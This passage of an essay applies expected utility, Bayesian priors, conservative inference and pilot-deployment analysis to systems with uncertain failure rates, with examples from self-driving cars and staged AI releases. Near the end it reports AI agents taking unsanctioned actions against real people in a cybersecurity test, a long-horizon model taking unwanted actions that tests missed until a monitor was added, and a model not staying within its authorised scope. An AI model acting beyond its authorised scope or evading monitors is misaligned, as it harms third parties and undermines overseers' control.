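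Even with unrelated patients, repetition does not always remove the aversion. Safra and Segal's main result is for Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. The result requires that these weights never exceed a fixed multiple of the best-guess probabilities, however many patients there are. A doctor who judged each treatment by the worst odds she thought possible would assume that every patient faced those odds. Unless she was extremely risk-averse, she would stay with a standard treatment that was only slightly worse on the best estimate.

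Safra and Segal cite Liu and Colman's experiment in support. The experiment's resetting urn fits their model of separate urns, but the result is not evidence of what people would do with a drug that might fail everyone alike.

### When the relation itself is unknown

An operator may have no clear idea how closely the rates are related. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, tested how people react to this kind of ignorance. They told subjects that two urns each held two balls, and that every ball was red or black, but said nothing about how the urns' contents were related. Subjects could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one urn, or on whether the colours of two balls, one from each urn, would match or differ.

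The value of the bets on two balls depends on how the urns are related. Someone who thinks that both urns have the same mix, and that zero, one and two red balls are equally likely, should assign a probability of 5/6 to the two balls matching. If the mixes are unrelated and red is as likely as black, the probability is 1/2.

Some subjects preferred a bet on red from one urn to a bet on a match, and a bet on black to a bet on different colours. As with Ellsberg's urns, no set of probabilities fits both choices, because the probabilities of red and black add up to one, and so do those of a match and different colours.

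To test whether a preference was strict, Epstein and Halevy raised the prize on one of the two bets from $25 to $26 and looked for people who still chose the other. Of 129 subjects, 35 made choices that no probabilities could explain. Of these, 25 preferred the single-urn bets and 10 preferred the bets on two balls. Another 34 acted as if they believed the colours were more likely to match, or more likely to differ.

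A separate group of 74 subjects compared each bet with various sure amounts of money. In this group 43 people (58%) made choices that no probabilities could explain, compared with 35 (27%) in the other group. The true frequency is therefore quite uncertain, and Epstein and Halevy could only guess at why the two methods gave different results. This reaction seems to differ from the one Ellsberg described, because only 25 of those 43 subjects and 20 of those 35 also made choices that no probabilities could explain when one of the urns had a known mix.

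An operator who maximises expected utility can treat ignorance about c like any other uncertainty, by averaging the expected loss over the possible relations between the rates. If B's runs are equally likely to share one rate or to have entirely separate ones, the expected loss is halfway between 20.1 and 11.1, or 15.6. A system with a known failure rate of about 0.0014 would have the same expected loss. An operator who turned down B for a system known to fail at a rate of 0.0016 would be accepting a higher expected loss to avoid not knowing how the rates are related, and expected utility gives no reason to do that.

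## Turning test results into a distribution over the failure rate

So far we have assumed that the operator believes system B has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing once in 100 runs. A tester can work out such beliefs by starting with a probability distribution over the failure rate, called the prior, and revising it as results come in to get the posterior. If the tests produce no failures, as they often will for a reliable system, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

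### Updating with the beta distribution

Suppose the tests produce r failures and s successes. If the failure rate is p, the probability of getting those results in that order is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, the operator multiplies the prior probability of each rate by this number, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

The arithmetic is easiest if the prior is a beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

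pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b are positive numbers. Multiplying this by pʳ(1 − p)ˢ gives another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + s in place of b. The operator therefore only has to add the failures to a and the successes to b. The mean, m, is a/(a + b), and the variance, v, is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1).

If a and b are both 1, the prior is uniform, meaning every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a is still 1 and b is 1,001, so the mean rate is 1/1,002. The standard deviation is almost the same as the mean, so the operator is still very unsure of the rate.

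Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of n runs without a failure is 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are also clean is therefore 1/2,001 divided by 1/1,001, or about 0.50. If the operator knew that the rate was 1/1,002, that chance would be about 0.37. The expected number of failures is just under one in both cases, but uncertainty about the rate makes a clean record more likely and also raises the chance of five or more failures from about 0.4% to about 3%.

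With the rising loss used earlier, the expected loss from the next 10,000 runs is about 12.1, compared with 11.1 at a known rate of 1/1,002. A known rate of about 0.00108, only 8% above the mean, would give the same expected loss as the uncertain rate. The uncertainty adds much less to the expected loss here than for B, because the variance is only about a ninth of B's. An operator whom the first failure would ruin is again better off with the uncertain rate.

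### How much depends on the prior

A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, in which a and b are both one half. It gives more weight than the uniform prior to rates close to 0 or 1. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it gives a mean failure rate of 1/2,002, about half the mean under the uniform prior. The table compares results for the two priors, for known rates, and for an operator who starts with the original beliefs about B.

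| Belief after 1,000 clean tests | Mean rate | No failures in next 1,000 runs | Five or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 in 1,002 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Known rate | 1 in 1,002 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 2,002 | 71% | 1.0% |
| Known rate | 1 in 2,002 | 61% | 0.02% |
| Original beliefs about B | 1 in 21 million | Over 99.99% | Under 0.001% |

The last row shows how strongly the result can depend on the prior. An operator who thought that B either never fails or fails once in 100 runs would be almost certain, after 1,000 clean tests, that it never fails. That conclusion depends on having ruled out every rate between zero and 1 in 100. A system that fails once in 5,000 runs would pass all 1,000 tests more than 80% of the time.

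The uniform prior is very pessimistic for most products, though it may look neutral. Before any tests, it gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time and only a 0.1% chance that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The Jeffreys prior raises that 0.1% to 2%.

The choice of prior matters less once the tests have produced several failures. After ten failures in 1,000 tests, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give mean rates of 0.0110 and 0.0105. But safety-critical systems rarely fail that often in testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people who choose a complete prior because it is plausible or convenient add assumptions they cannot justify. When there are few or no failures, these assumptions can seriously affect the conclusion.

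### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and his co-authors recommend conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed for assessing critical software. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one least favourable to the claim the assessor wants to make.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 runs, perhaps because most earlier systems that passed the same design checks met that target. The assessor has no view on how the other 10% of the probability is spread over higher rates, and wants to claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

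Clean tests favour low rates over high ones. The worst prior therefore makes the good rates as high as it can, and the bad rates as low as it can, so that the tests do little to tell them apart. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

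This reaches 95% after 830 tests. An assessor who was only 10% sure of the target at the start would need 5,710. A uniform prior requires 2,994, so conservative inference can require fewer or more tests than a uniform prior, depending on how much initial confidence in the target the assessor can defend.

No prior that fits the stated beliefs gives less confidence in the claim, but this guarantee does not protect an assessor whose 90% is too high. It also assumes that the tests are independent given the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

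The guarantee also covers only one claim at a time, because the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. After 1,000 clean tests, if the same assessor asks about the expected loss from the next 10,000 runs, the worst prior puts the 10% at a failure rate of about 1 in 800, which makes the expected loss about 1.5. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior from a different question can only make the answer too optimistic.

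The method can require many tests. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants to be about 82% sure that the next 1,000 runs will be free of failures. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean tests. They then divide the possible failure rates into three ranges, keep the probability that the uniform prior gives to each range, and discard its other details. The assessor now needs between about 43,000 and 52,000 clean tests, depending on where the ranges divide. The smaller number for the uniform prior depends on its assumption about how the probability is spread within each range.

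The assessor with the 90% belief can never support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, however long the system runs without failing. After even one failure, the method gives that assessor no assurance about future runs, because the worst prior in that case puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the other 10% on rates close to one. To avoid this, the assessor needs grounds for saying that the system was probably very reliable but not perfect.

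Bev Littlewood and David Wright argued in 1997 that when developers fix a fault after a failed test, it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. In the example with the uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,681. A developer who restarted the count would need at most 9,204 in total, even if the failure came on the last of the original 4,602 tests.

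The record should also show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that may brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. If the log counts both as failures without distinguishing them, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the log conservatively.

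Conservative inference gives an operator a bound on the answer, whereas expected utility requires a single distribution. If the new system has higher expected utility than the alternative even under the worst prior, the operator can choose it without settling on a prior. If the worst prior favours the alternative, the operator still has to decide how likely the different rates are. Rejecting the new system just because one possible prior counts against it would mean following a decision rule other than maximising expected utility.

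### The miles needed to test a self-driving car

Showing that a failure rate is very low can require a lot of testing. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. If the cars were any worse than human drivers, they would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. With a uniform prior over the failure rate per mile, the probability that the cars are at least as safe reaches 95% at the same distance, to within a mile.

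In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra noted that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover this distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Testing other claims about deaths and injuries could require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone.

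Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative inference. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a death. One who was 10% sure would need 476 million. A strong starting belief is less useful after a death. The assessor who began 90% sure would then need 3.9 billion miles with only that one death to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor with a uniform prior.

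Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. The method also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo's miles come from several cities and from software that has changed over time.

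The peer-reviewed evidence covers a shorter distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), these results show the largest reduction relative to human drivers in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and also a significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries.

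Waymo made that comparison itself, but an independent study had a similar result. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The count includes only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police.

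Insurance claims suggest that little of the difference arises because the average human driver has an older car with fewer safety features, as some critics object. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

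The Institute's figure is based on 64 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. With that many crashes, using a Jeffreys prior instead of a uniform one changes the mean by less than 1%, and the standard deviation is about an eighth of the mean. We therefore know the overall crash rate over those miles fairly well. The rate of fatal crashes is much less certain because they are rare.

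### When tests differ from use

The overall crash rate hides differences between cities. The Institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the true rate there may well be lower, but driving more miles in Phoenix would not settle whether it is.

The failure rate in use equals the rate in tests plus the gap between them. If the operator's beliefs about the test rate and the gap are independent, the variance of the rate in use is the variance of the test rate plus the variance of the gap. More tests of the same kind reduce the variance of the test rate towards zero but don't change the variance of the gap.

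Suppose an operator tests a record-processing system on a million records without a failure, but none of them contains an accented name. The operator thinks there is a 5% chance that accented names in customers' records will make the system fail once in 100 runs. Otherwise, its failure rate will be the same as in the tests, where it is almost certainly negligible.

The average failure rate in use is then about 0.0005. Over 10,000 runs, there is still a 5% chance of about a hundred failures, and the expected loss is about 10.1, compared with 5.3 if the rate were known to be 0.0005. Testing a few hundred records with accented names would probably change these figures, but testing a second million without them would not.

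Zhao and colleagues work out a similar case for a car that moves from one city to another. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in City A, which is enough for the assessor who began 90% sure. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car must drive another 19 million miles in City B without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million.

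More driving in City A cannot make up for this doubt. The worst prior puts the other 20% on the car being almost perfect in City A but not quite safe enough in City B. A clean record in City A is what we would expect if that were true, so each further clean mile there makes that case slightly more probable relative to the alternatives. By their formula, no amount of driving in City A alone could make the assessor more than 78% confident that the car is safe in City B.

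Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can leave a similar gap. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. With a uniform prior, this count gives a mean rate of about 9%. But the testers had switched off some safety filters and allowed open internet access, and the Institute could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

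The operator can narrow the gap only with evidence from the conditions of use. For example, it could test the record-processing system on a random sample of customers' records. If no such sample exists before release, the operator may have to get this evidence from a pilot.

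## Choosing between full deployment, a pilot and waiting

In a pilot, the operator runs a few instances first and uses the results to decide whether to run the rest. In most of the calculations so far, the operator commits to all 10,000 runs in advance. If the operator can stop early, uncertainty about B's failure rate can be a reason to choose B.

### A pilot of 500 runs

Suppose each run gives a benefit of 1, even if it fails, and each failure causes a loss of 1,100. The operator is risk-neutral, so only the average result matters. Running A 10,000 times gives a total benefit of 10,000 and causes ten failures on average, for an average loss of 11,000. The operator has a net loss of 1,000 on average and should not deploy A.

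Full deployment of B is just as bad. If B never fails, it earns 10,000. If its failure rate is 1 in 100, about a hundred failures cost 110,000, for a net loss of 100,000. The average is 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = −1,000.

Now suppose the operator runs B 500 times and continues with the other 9,500 runs only if there are no failures.

- If B never fails, it passes the pilot and earns the full 10,000.
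- If B's rate is 0.01, the pilot has five failures on average, which cost 5,500 against a benefit of 500. The chance that a bad B passes anyway is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the pilot catches it with probability 0.993. If it does pass, the remaining runs lose another 95,000 on average, which adds about 620 to the expected loss. The total is about 5,620.

The plan is therefore worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 5,620, or about 8,440. To be worth as much, a system with a known failure rate would have to fail as rarely as once in about 7,000 runs. That rate is about a seventh of B's average rate, whereas the equivalent known rate was 1.7 times B's average under the rising loss used earlier, with no chance to stop.

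The operator already knows A's failure rate, so a 500-run pilot of A would lose 50 on average and teach the operator nothing useful.

B would be better still if its failure rate were even more uncertain. Suppose B has a 95% chance of never failing and a 5% chance of failing once in 50 runs. Its average failure rate is still 0.001, but the same pilot plan is now worth about 8,970.

An operator who knew the failure rate p would value 10,000 runs at 10,000 × (1 − 1,100p), and would deploy the system only if this was positive. The operator's best expected value therefore falls linearly as p rises, reaches zero at the break-even rate of 1/1,100, and stays at zero above that. This value is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality a wider spread of rates around the same mean cannot lower its average. For B the average is 9,000, and the pilot achieves most of that value.

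### The value of information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. He showed that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

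With the information, the agent can choose the best option for each possible result instead of having to choose one option for all of them. The agent could still choose the same option every time, so the information cannot lower expected utility. It raises expected utility if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

With B, the pilot has no failures about 90% of the time, and the other 9,500 runs are then worth about 9,420 on average. If there is a failure, the operator stops and gets nothing more. The information from the pilot is therefore worth about 8,490. The pilot itself loses 50 on average, so the net value is the same 8,440.

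Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing. Even if all ten runs of a pilot are clean, B's average failure rate is still slightly above the break-even rate. An operator who must then choose between all the remaining runs and none would therefore refuse to deploy B whatever the pilot found. Eleven clean runs are just enough to change the decision.

Good's proof assumes that the information is free, that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem, and that observing doesn't change the facts on which success depends. A pilot of a fraud filter could violate the last assumption by showing criminals how to get past it, and the full deployment would then fail more often than the pilot suggested. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false when stated without restrictions. Agents averse to ambiguity itself may also turn down free information, because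 they don't maximise expected utility.

### Bandit problems

Statisticians study these choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which to play next. Each play gives the gambler a payout and some information about that machine's rate. A gambler who always plays the machine that currently looks best may never discover a better one.

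The operator is in effect choosing between an unknown machine, B, and one that always pays zero, which represents not running B. If the results arrive one at a time, the operator can run B until it fails and doesn't need a pilot of fixed size. A bad B runs 100 times on average before its first failure, for a net loss of 1,000. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 8,900.

On these terms, B would be worth trying even if the operator were 90% sure it was bad, because the expected value would be 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 100. B's average failure rate would then be nine times A's, and A would still not be worth running.

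This depends on having enough runs left to use what the operator learns. With the original beliefs about B, the operator should not start if there will be 22 or fewer runs. For a single run, B loses 0.1 on average, the same as A.

In the 1970s John Gittins solved a large class of these problems. If the machines are independent and the gambler discounts future payouts at a constant rate, the best strategy is to score each machine and always play the one with the highest score. A machine's score is the guaranteed payout per play that the gambler would find just as attractive as the machine. When the payout rate is uncertain, the score is at least as high as the expected payout, because the gambler can stop playing if the results are poor.

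### Waiting before an irreversible choice

An operator can also learn by waiting, if someone else is testing B or already using it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if developing a wilderness is irreversible, and people may later learn more about its value, leaving it alone for now has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion about irreversible investments the same year. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

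Suppose B runs inside devices that nobody can recall or switch off, so the operator must commit to all the runs at once. The operator thinks there is a 5% chance that B is bad. Deploying it now is worth 0.95 × 10,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = 4,500. If the operator waits a year, another company's results will show whether B is bad, but there will be time for only 8,000 runs. The operator would then deploy B only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8,000 = 7,600. The operator should wait, even though immediate deployment has a positive expected value.

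The operator should wait only if deployment is irreversible and waiting would reveal something about B. An operator who could stop B at its first failure would do better to start now, which has an expected value of 9,450. If waiting would reveal nothing about B, it would only cut the value of deployment from 4,500 to 3,600.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If B would replace a more dangerous system, the old system will keep killing people during the wait. When the operator can choose any size of deployment, the chance to learn does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

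### When a pilot stops helping

If all 10,000 instances start at once, the operator learns B's rate too late to use it, and the expected value returns to −1,000. Delayed results also lower the expected value, but by less. For example, if the operator starts another 2,000 runs before seeing the results of the first 500, the plan's expected value is about 6,450.

Some failures, such as a corrupted record that nobody opens for months, may not show until after the operator has decided. If only one failure in five shows in time, a bad B passes the 500-run pilot about 37% of the time, and the plan is worth about 5,000. A longer pilot would help, and so would waiting longer before judging the first 500 runs.

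A pilot also exposes people to real failures, and stopping it does not undo them. Suppose the first failure causes a loss of 110,000 and later ones cause no further loss. Full deployment of B is again worth −1,000. The pilot plan is worth about −1,940, because the operator nearly always discovers a bad B by suffering the whole loss, and then gives up the benefit of the remaining runs. The operator should test B where a failure does no harm, or not use it at all. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, raised a similar objection to staged releases of AI. He said gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them (Fortune, 2025).

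A pilot on unusually easy cases can be useless. If B's fault affects only accented names and none of the 500 pilot records contains one, a bad B will always pass. An operator who continued because of that result would lose about 450 on average.

The calculation also assumes that the operator will stop if the pilot fails. By the end of a pilot, the operator may have promised customers a launch date, and a few failures are easy to explain away. If there is an even chance that the operator will ignore a failed pilot, the plan is worth about 3,700 instead of 8,440.

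### A pilot when losses rise

Suppose now that losses rise as in the earlier examples, so that K failures cause a loss of 1,100 × (K + 0.01K²). Committing to all 10,000 runs of B then has an expected value of about −12,100, compared with −2,200 for A. The 500-run pilot is still worth about 8,300.

The table shows the value of starting B with batches of different sizes. The operator does the first runs all at once, and does the rest only if no run in that first batch fails.

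| Runs in first batch | Chance that a bad B passes | Value, equal losses | Value, rising losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 7,500 | 6,100 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 8,400 | 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 8,000 | 7,900 |
| 2,000 | Near 0 | 7,000 | 6,500 |
| 5,000 | Near 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | No runs left to stop | −1,000 | −12,100 |

Uncertainty about B's failure rate has two opposing effects. It makes the first batch's results useful, because they may let the operator avoid a bad system. But it also makes the number of failures within that batch more variable, which raises the expected loss when each further failure does more harm than the last. If B is bad, it fails only about five times in a batch of 500, which still gives the operator nearly all of the information, compared with about fifty times in a batch of 5,000 before the operator can react.

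With equal losses, the operator can start up to about 9,000 runs at once before the plan becomes worse than not deploying B. With rising losses, this limit falls to about 5,550. But rising losses also make it more harmful to let a bad system through, so the best first batch grows slightly, from about 455 to 515.

### Setting the size, the stopping rule and the steps

An operator can plan a pilot as follows.

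1. Work out the break-even failure rate. With equal losses, this is the benefit of a run divided by the cost of a failure, here 1/1,100. If losses rise, compare the expected value of the remaining runs with that of stopping, and count the failures that have already happened.
2. Check how much harm the pilot itself could do if the system is as bad as the operator thinks possible. If even one failure would be intolerable, use a test that can't hurt anyone, or wait for other evidence.
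3. Choose a size that would probably reveal a dangerous rate. A system with failure rate q passes N runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, the operator needs 459 runs if the rate is 0.01 and 2,301 if it is 0.002. These are only starting points, because a larger pilot also causes more failures. The operator should calculate the value of several sizes, as in the table.
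4. Decide in advance how many failures will stop the deployment, which failures count, and how long to wait for late ones. Give the decision to someone who won't be under pressure to launch.
5. Expand in steps, and keep the stopping rule in force after each one. Starting with 100 runs of B, then 200, 400 and 800 before the remaining 8,500 is worth about 8,800 with equal losses, compared with 8,440 for a single pilot of 500. Each step should wait until most failures from the previous step would have appeared.

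The operator should stop at the first failure because a good B never fails. If a good B instead failed once in 10,000 runs, then after one failure in 500 runs there would be about a 7% chance that B is bad. B's expected failure rate would be about 0.0008, just below break-even, so the operator should continue, preferably with another small step. After two failures in 500 runs, the chance that B is bad would be about 89%, and the operator should stop.

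The conclusion to draw from a clean pilot depends on the prior. If an operator starts with a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 500 clean runs is 1 in 502, more than twice the break-even rate. That operator should not yet commit to the other 9,500 runs, and would need 1,099 clean runs in total to bring the expected rate below break-even.

It is also a mistake to repeat a failed pilot and count only the clean attempt. A bad B has a 37% chance of passing a pilot of 100 runs, but about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three such pilots. An operator who updates by Bayes' theorem may check the results as often as they like and stop at any point, provided they count every run.

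### Staged releases of AI systems in 2026

AI developers often release systems in stages, though not necessarily for this reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case much like a pilot. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods, and paused access after the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's tests had missed. It used these failures to design new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it.

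OpenAI restored limited access after replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company says it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It does not say how many sessions this covers, so outsiders cannot use the result to estimate a failure rate. The replays also came from known failures, so they are weak evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen.

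Releasing a model in stages can also reduce harm from later misuse by giving defenders a head start, even if the developer learns nothing from the first stage. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions and expand access later for defensive work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release was initially restricted to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities.

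On the day the first organisations got access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would have the model "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A gap of days can reveal failures that appear quickly, but not those that take weeks to detect.

OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. By then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

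## Comparing the result with rules that are averse to ambiguity itself

An expected-utility operator avoids system B only when its unknown failure rate makes the likely totals worse. Under several other decision rules, an operator would avoid B simply because the rate is unknown. Machina and Siniscalchi describe about a dozen such rules, most of which economists devised to allow for choices like the ones Ellsberg's subjects made. Over a long deployment, one of these rules can match the expected-utility calculation exactly. In other cases the rules lead to different choices, and an operator who confuses them can end up with many more failures.

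### Three rules that allow for ambiguity aversion

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent starts with a set C of probability distributions that seem reasonable, works out an option's expected utility under each one, and keeps the lowest figure:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)].

Here f is the option, u(f) is the utility of its outcome, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. The agent picks the option with the highest V. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

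An operator who refuses to assign probabilities to B's two possible rates would include in C every way of dividing the probability between them. The worst division puts all of it on the rate of 0.01. With the earlier utilities of 1 for a successful run and −500 for a failed one, a single run of B under that division has an expected utility of −4.01, compared with 0.499 for A.

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler published the same year, uses weights that need not add up to one. If an option has a better outcome when event E happens and a worse one otherwise, its value is

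V(f) = w(E) × u(better) + [1 − w(E)] × u(worse),

where w(E) is the weight of E. With more outcomes, the agent ranks them from best to worst, and each one counts for the amount that it adds to the weight of those above it. For example, an operator might give a weight of 0.8 to B never failing and 0.05 to B being bad. The missing 0.15 goes to whichever outcome is worse, so the bad rate counts for 0.2 when the operator considers running B. Maxmin gives the same answer if C allows any probability from 5% to 20% that B is bad.

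The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, keeps the operator's probabilities of 90% and 10%. Its formula is

V(f) = the sum, over the possible rates p, of μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)]),

where μ(p) is the probability of the rate p, E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility at that rate, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility matters more when expected utility is already low, so the agent dislikes not knowing the rate.

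Suppose a failed run has a utility of −1 and a successful one 0, so one run has an expected utility of −p. Let φ(x) be −x² for x from −1 to 0. A is then worth −0.000001 and B is worth −0.1 × 0.0001, or −0.00001. B is as bad as a system with a known failure rate of about 0.0032, even for a single run.

### How a long series gives the same formula

Now consider an expected-utility operator who cares about the share of runs that fail. Let U(x) be the utility of a share x. Over a very long series with a shared rate, the share of failures settles near p, so the expected utility of the series approaches

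the sum, over the possible rates p, of μ(p) × U(p).

This is the smooth model's formula for one run, with U(p) in place of φ(−p). If U(x) is −x², B is again as bad as a known rate of about 0.0032. The two operators would rank all systems the same way, though one dislikes a high share of failures and the other dislikes not knowing the rate.

The formulas also match for shorter series. For any number of runs, expected utility is the average of g(p), where g(p) is the expected utility of the whole series at a known rate p. When the operator is risk-averse over totals and there are at least two runs, g is concave and has the same role as φ.

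But g depends on the number of runs and on how losses grow, and it is a straight line for a single run. In the smooth model, φ is a fixed attitude of the agent that applies equally to one run and to 10,000.

### Where the rules disagree

For each rule, the table gives the known failure rate that is exactly as bad as B. The maxmin operator allows any probabilities for the two rates, including the possibility that every run has the bad one. The smooth operator applies the φ used above to the negative of the expected loss.

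| Case | Expected utility | Maxmin | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 runs, shared rate, equal loss per failure | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 runs, separate rates, equal loss per failure | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 runs, shared rate, loss of K + 0.01K² | 0.0017 | 0.0100 | 0.0044 |

In the first two rows, expected utility gives a different result from both of the other rules. An operator who would pay to avoid B when there is only one run, or when every failure does the same harm, is not maximising expected utility.

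Maxmin differs from the other two rules when each run draws its own failure rate. The expected number of failures given all 10,000 rates is then almost certainly close to ten, so a smooth operator who judges the series as a whole has little ambiguity left to dislike. The maxmin operator still considers that every run might have the bad rate.

Confusing these rules can lead an operator to choose a system with a much higher expected loss. With the loss K + 0.01K², B's expected loss is about 20, but an operator using maxmin would evaluate it at about 201, the expected loss if B is certainly bad. The operator would therefore choose a system with a known failure rate of 0.009 over B, even though that system's expected loss is about 172. The operator would be accepting about 90 failures to avoid a one in ten chance of about 100.

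Maxmin also does not account for cases in which an unknown rate is an advantage. For example, if more than five failures would ruin the operator, B is much safer than A. But ruin is almost certain at B's worst rate, so the maxmin operator chooses A.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An operator can make a similar mistake while believing they are maximising expected utility. Suppose an analyst knows that B is as bad as a system with a known failure rate of 0.0017. To be safe, the analyst reports 0.0017 as B's average rate, which amounts to raising the chance that B is bad from 10% to 17%. A colleague then applies the rising loss to these figures and gets 0.17 × 201, or about 34.

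The operator has now penalized B twice for its unknown rate, once in the pessimistic average and once in the loss function. B looks as bad as a system with a known failure rate of about 0.0027. The operator might therefore choose a system known to fail at a rate of 0.0025 over B, even though that system's expected loss is 31.5 and B's is 20.1.

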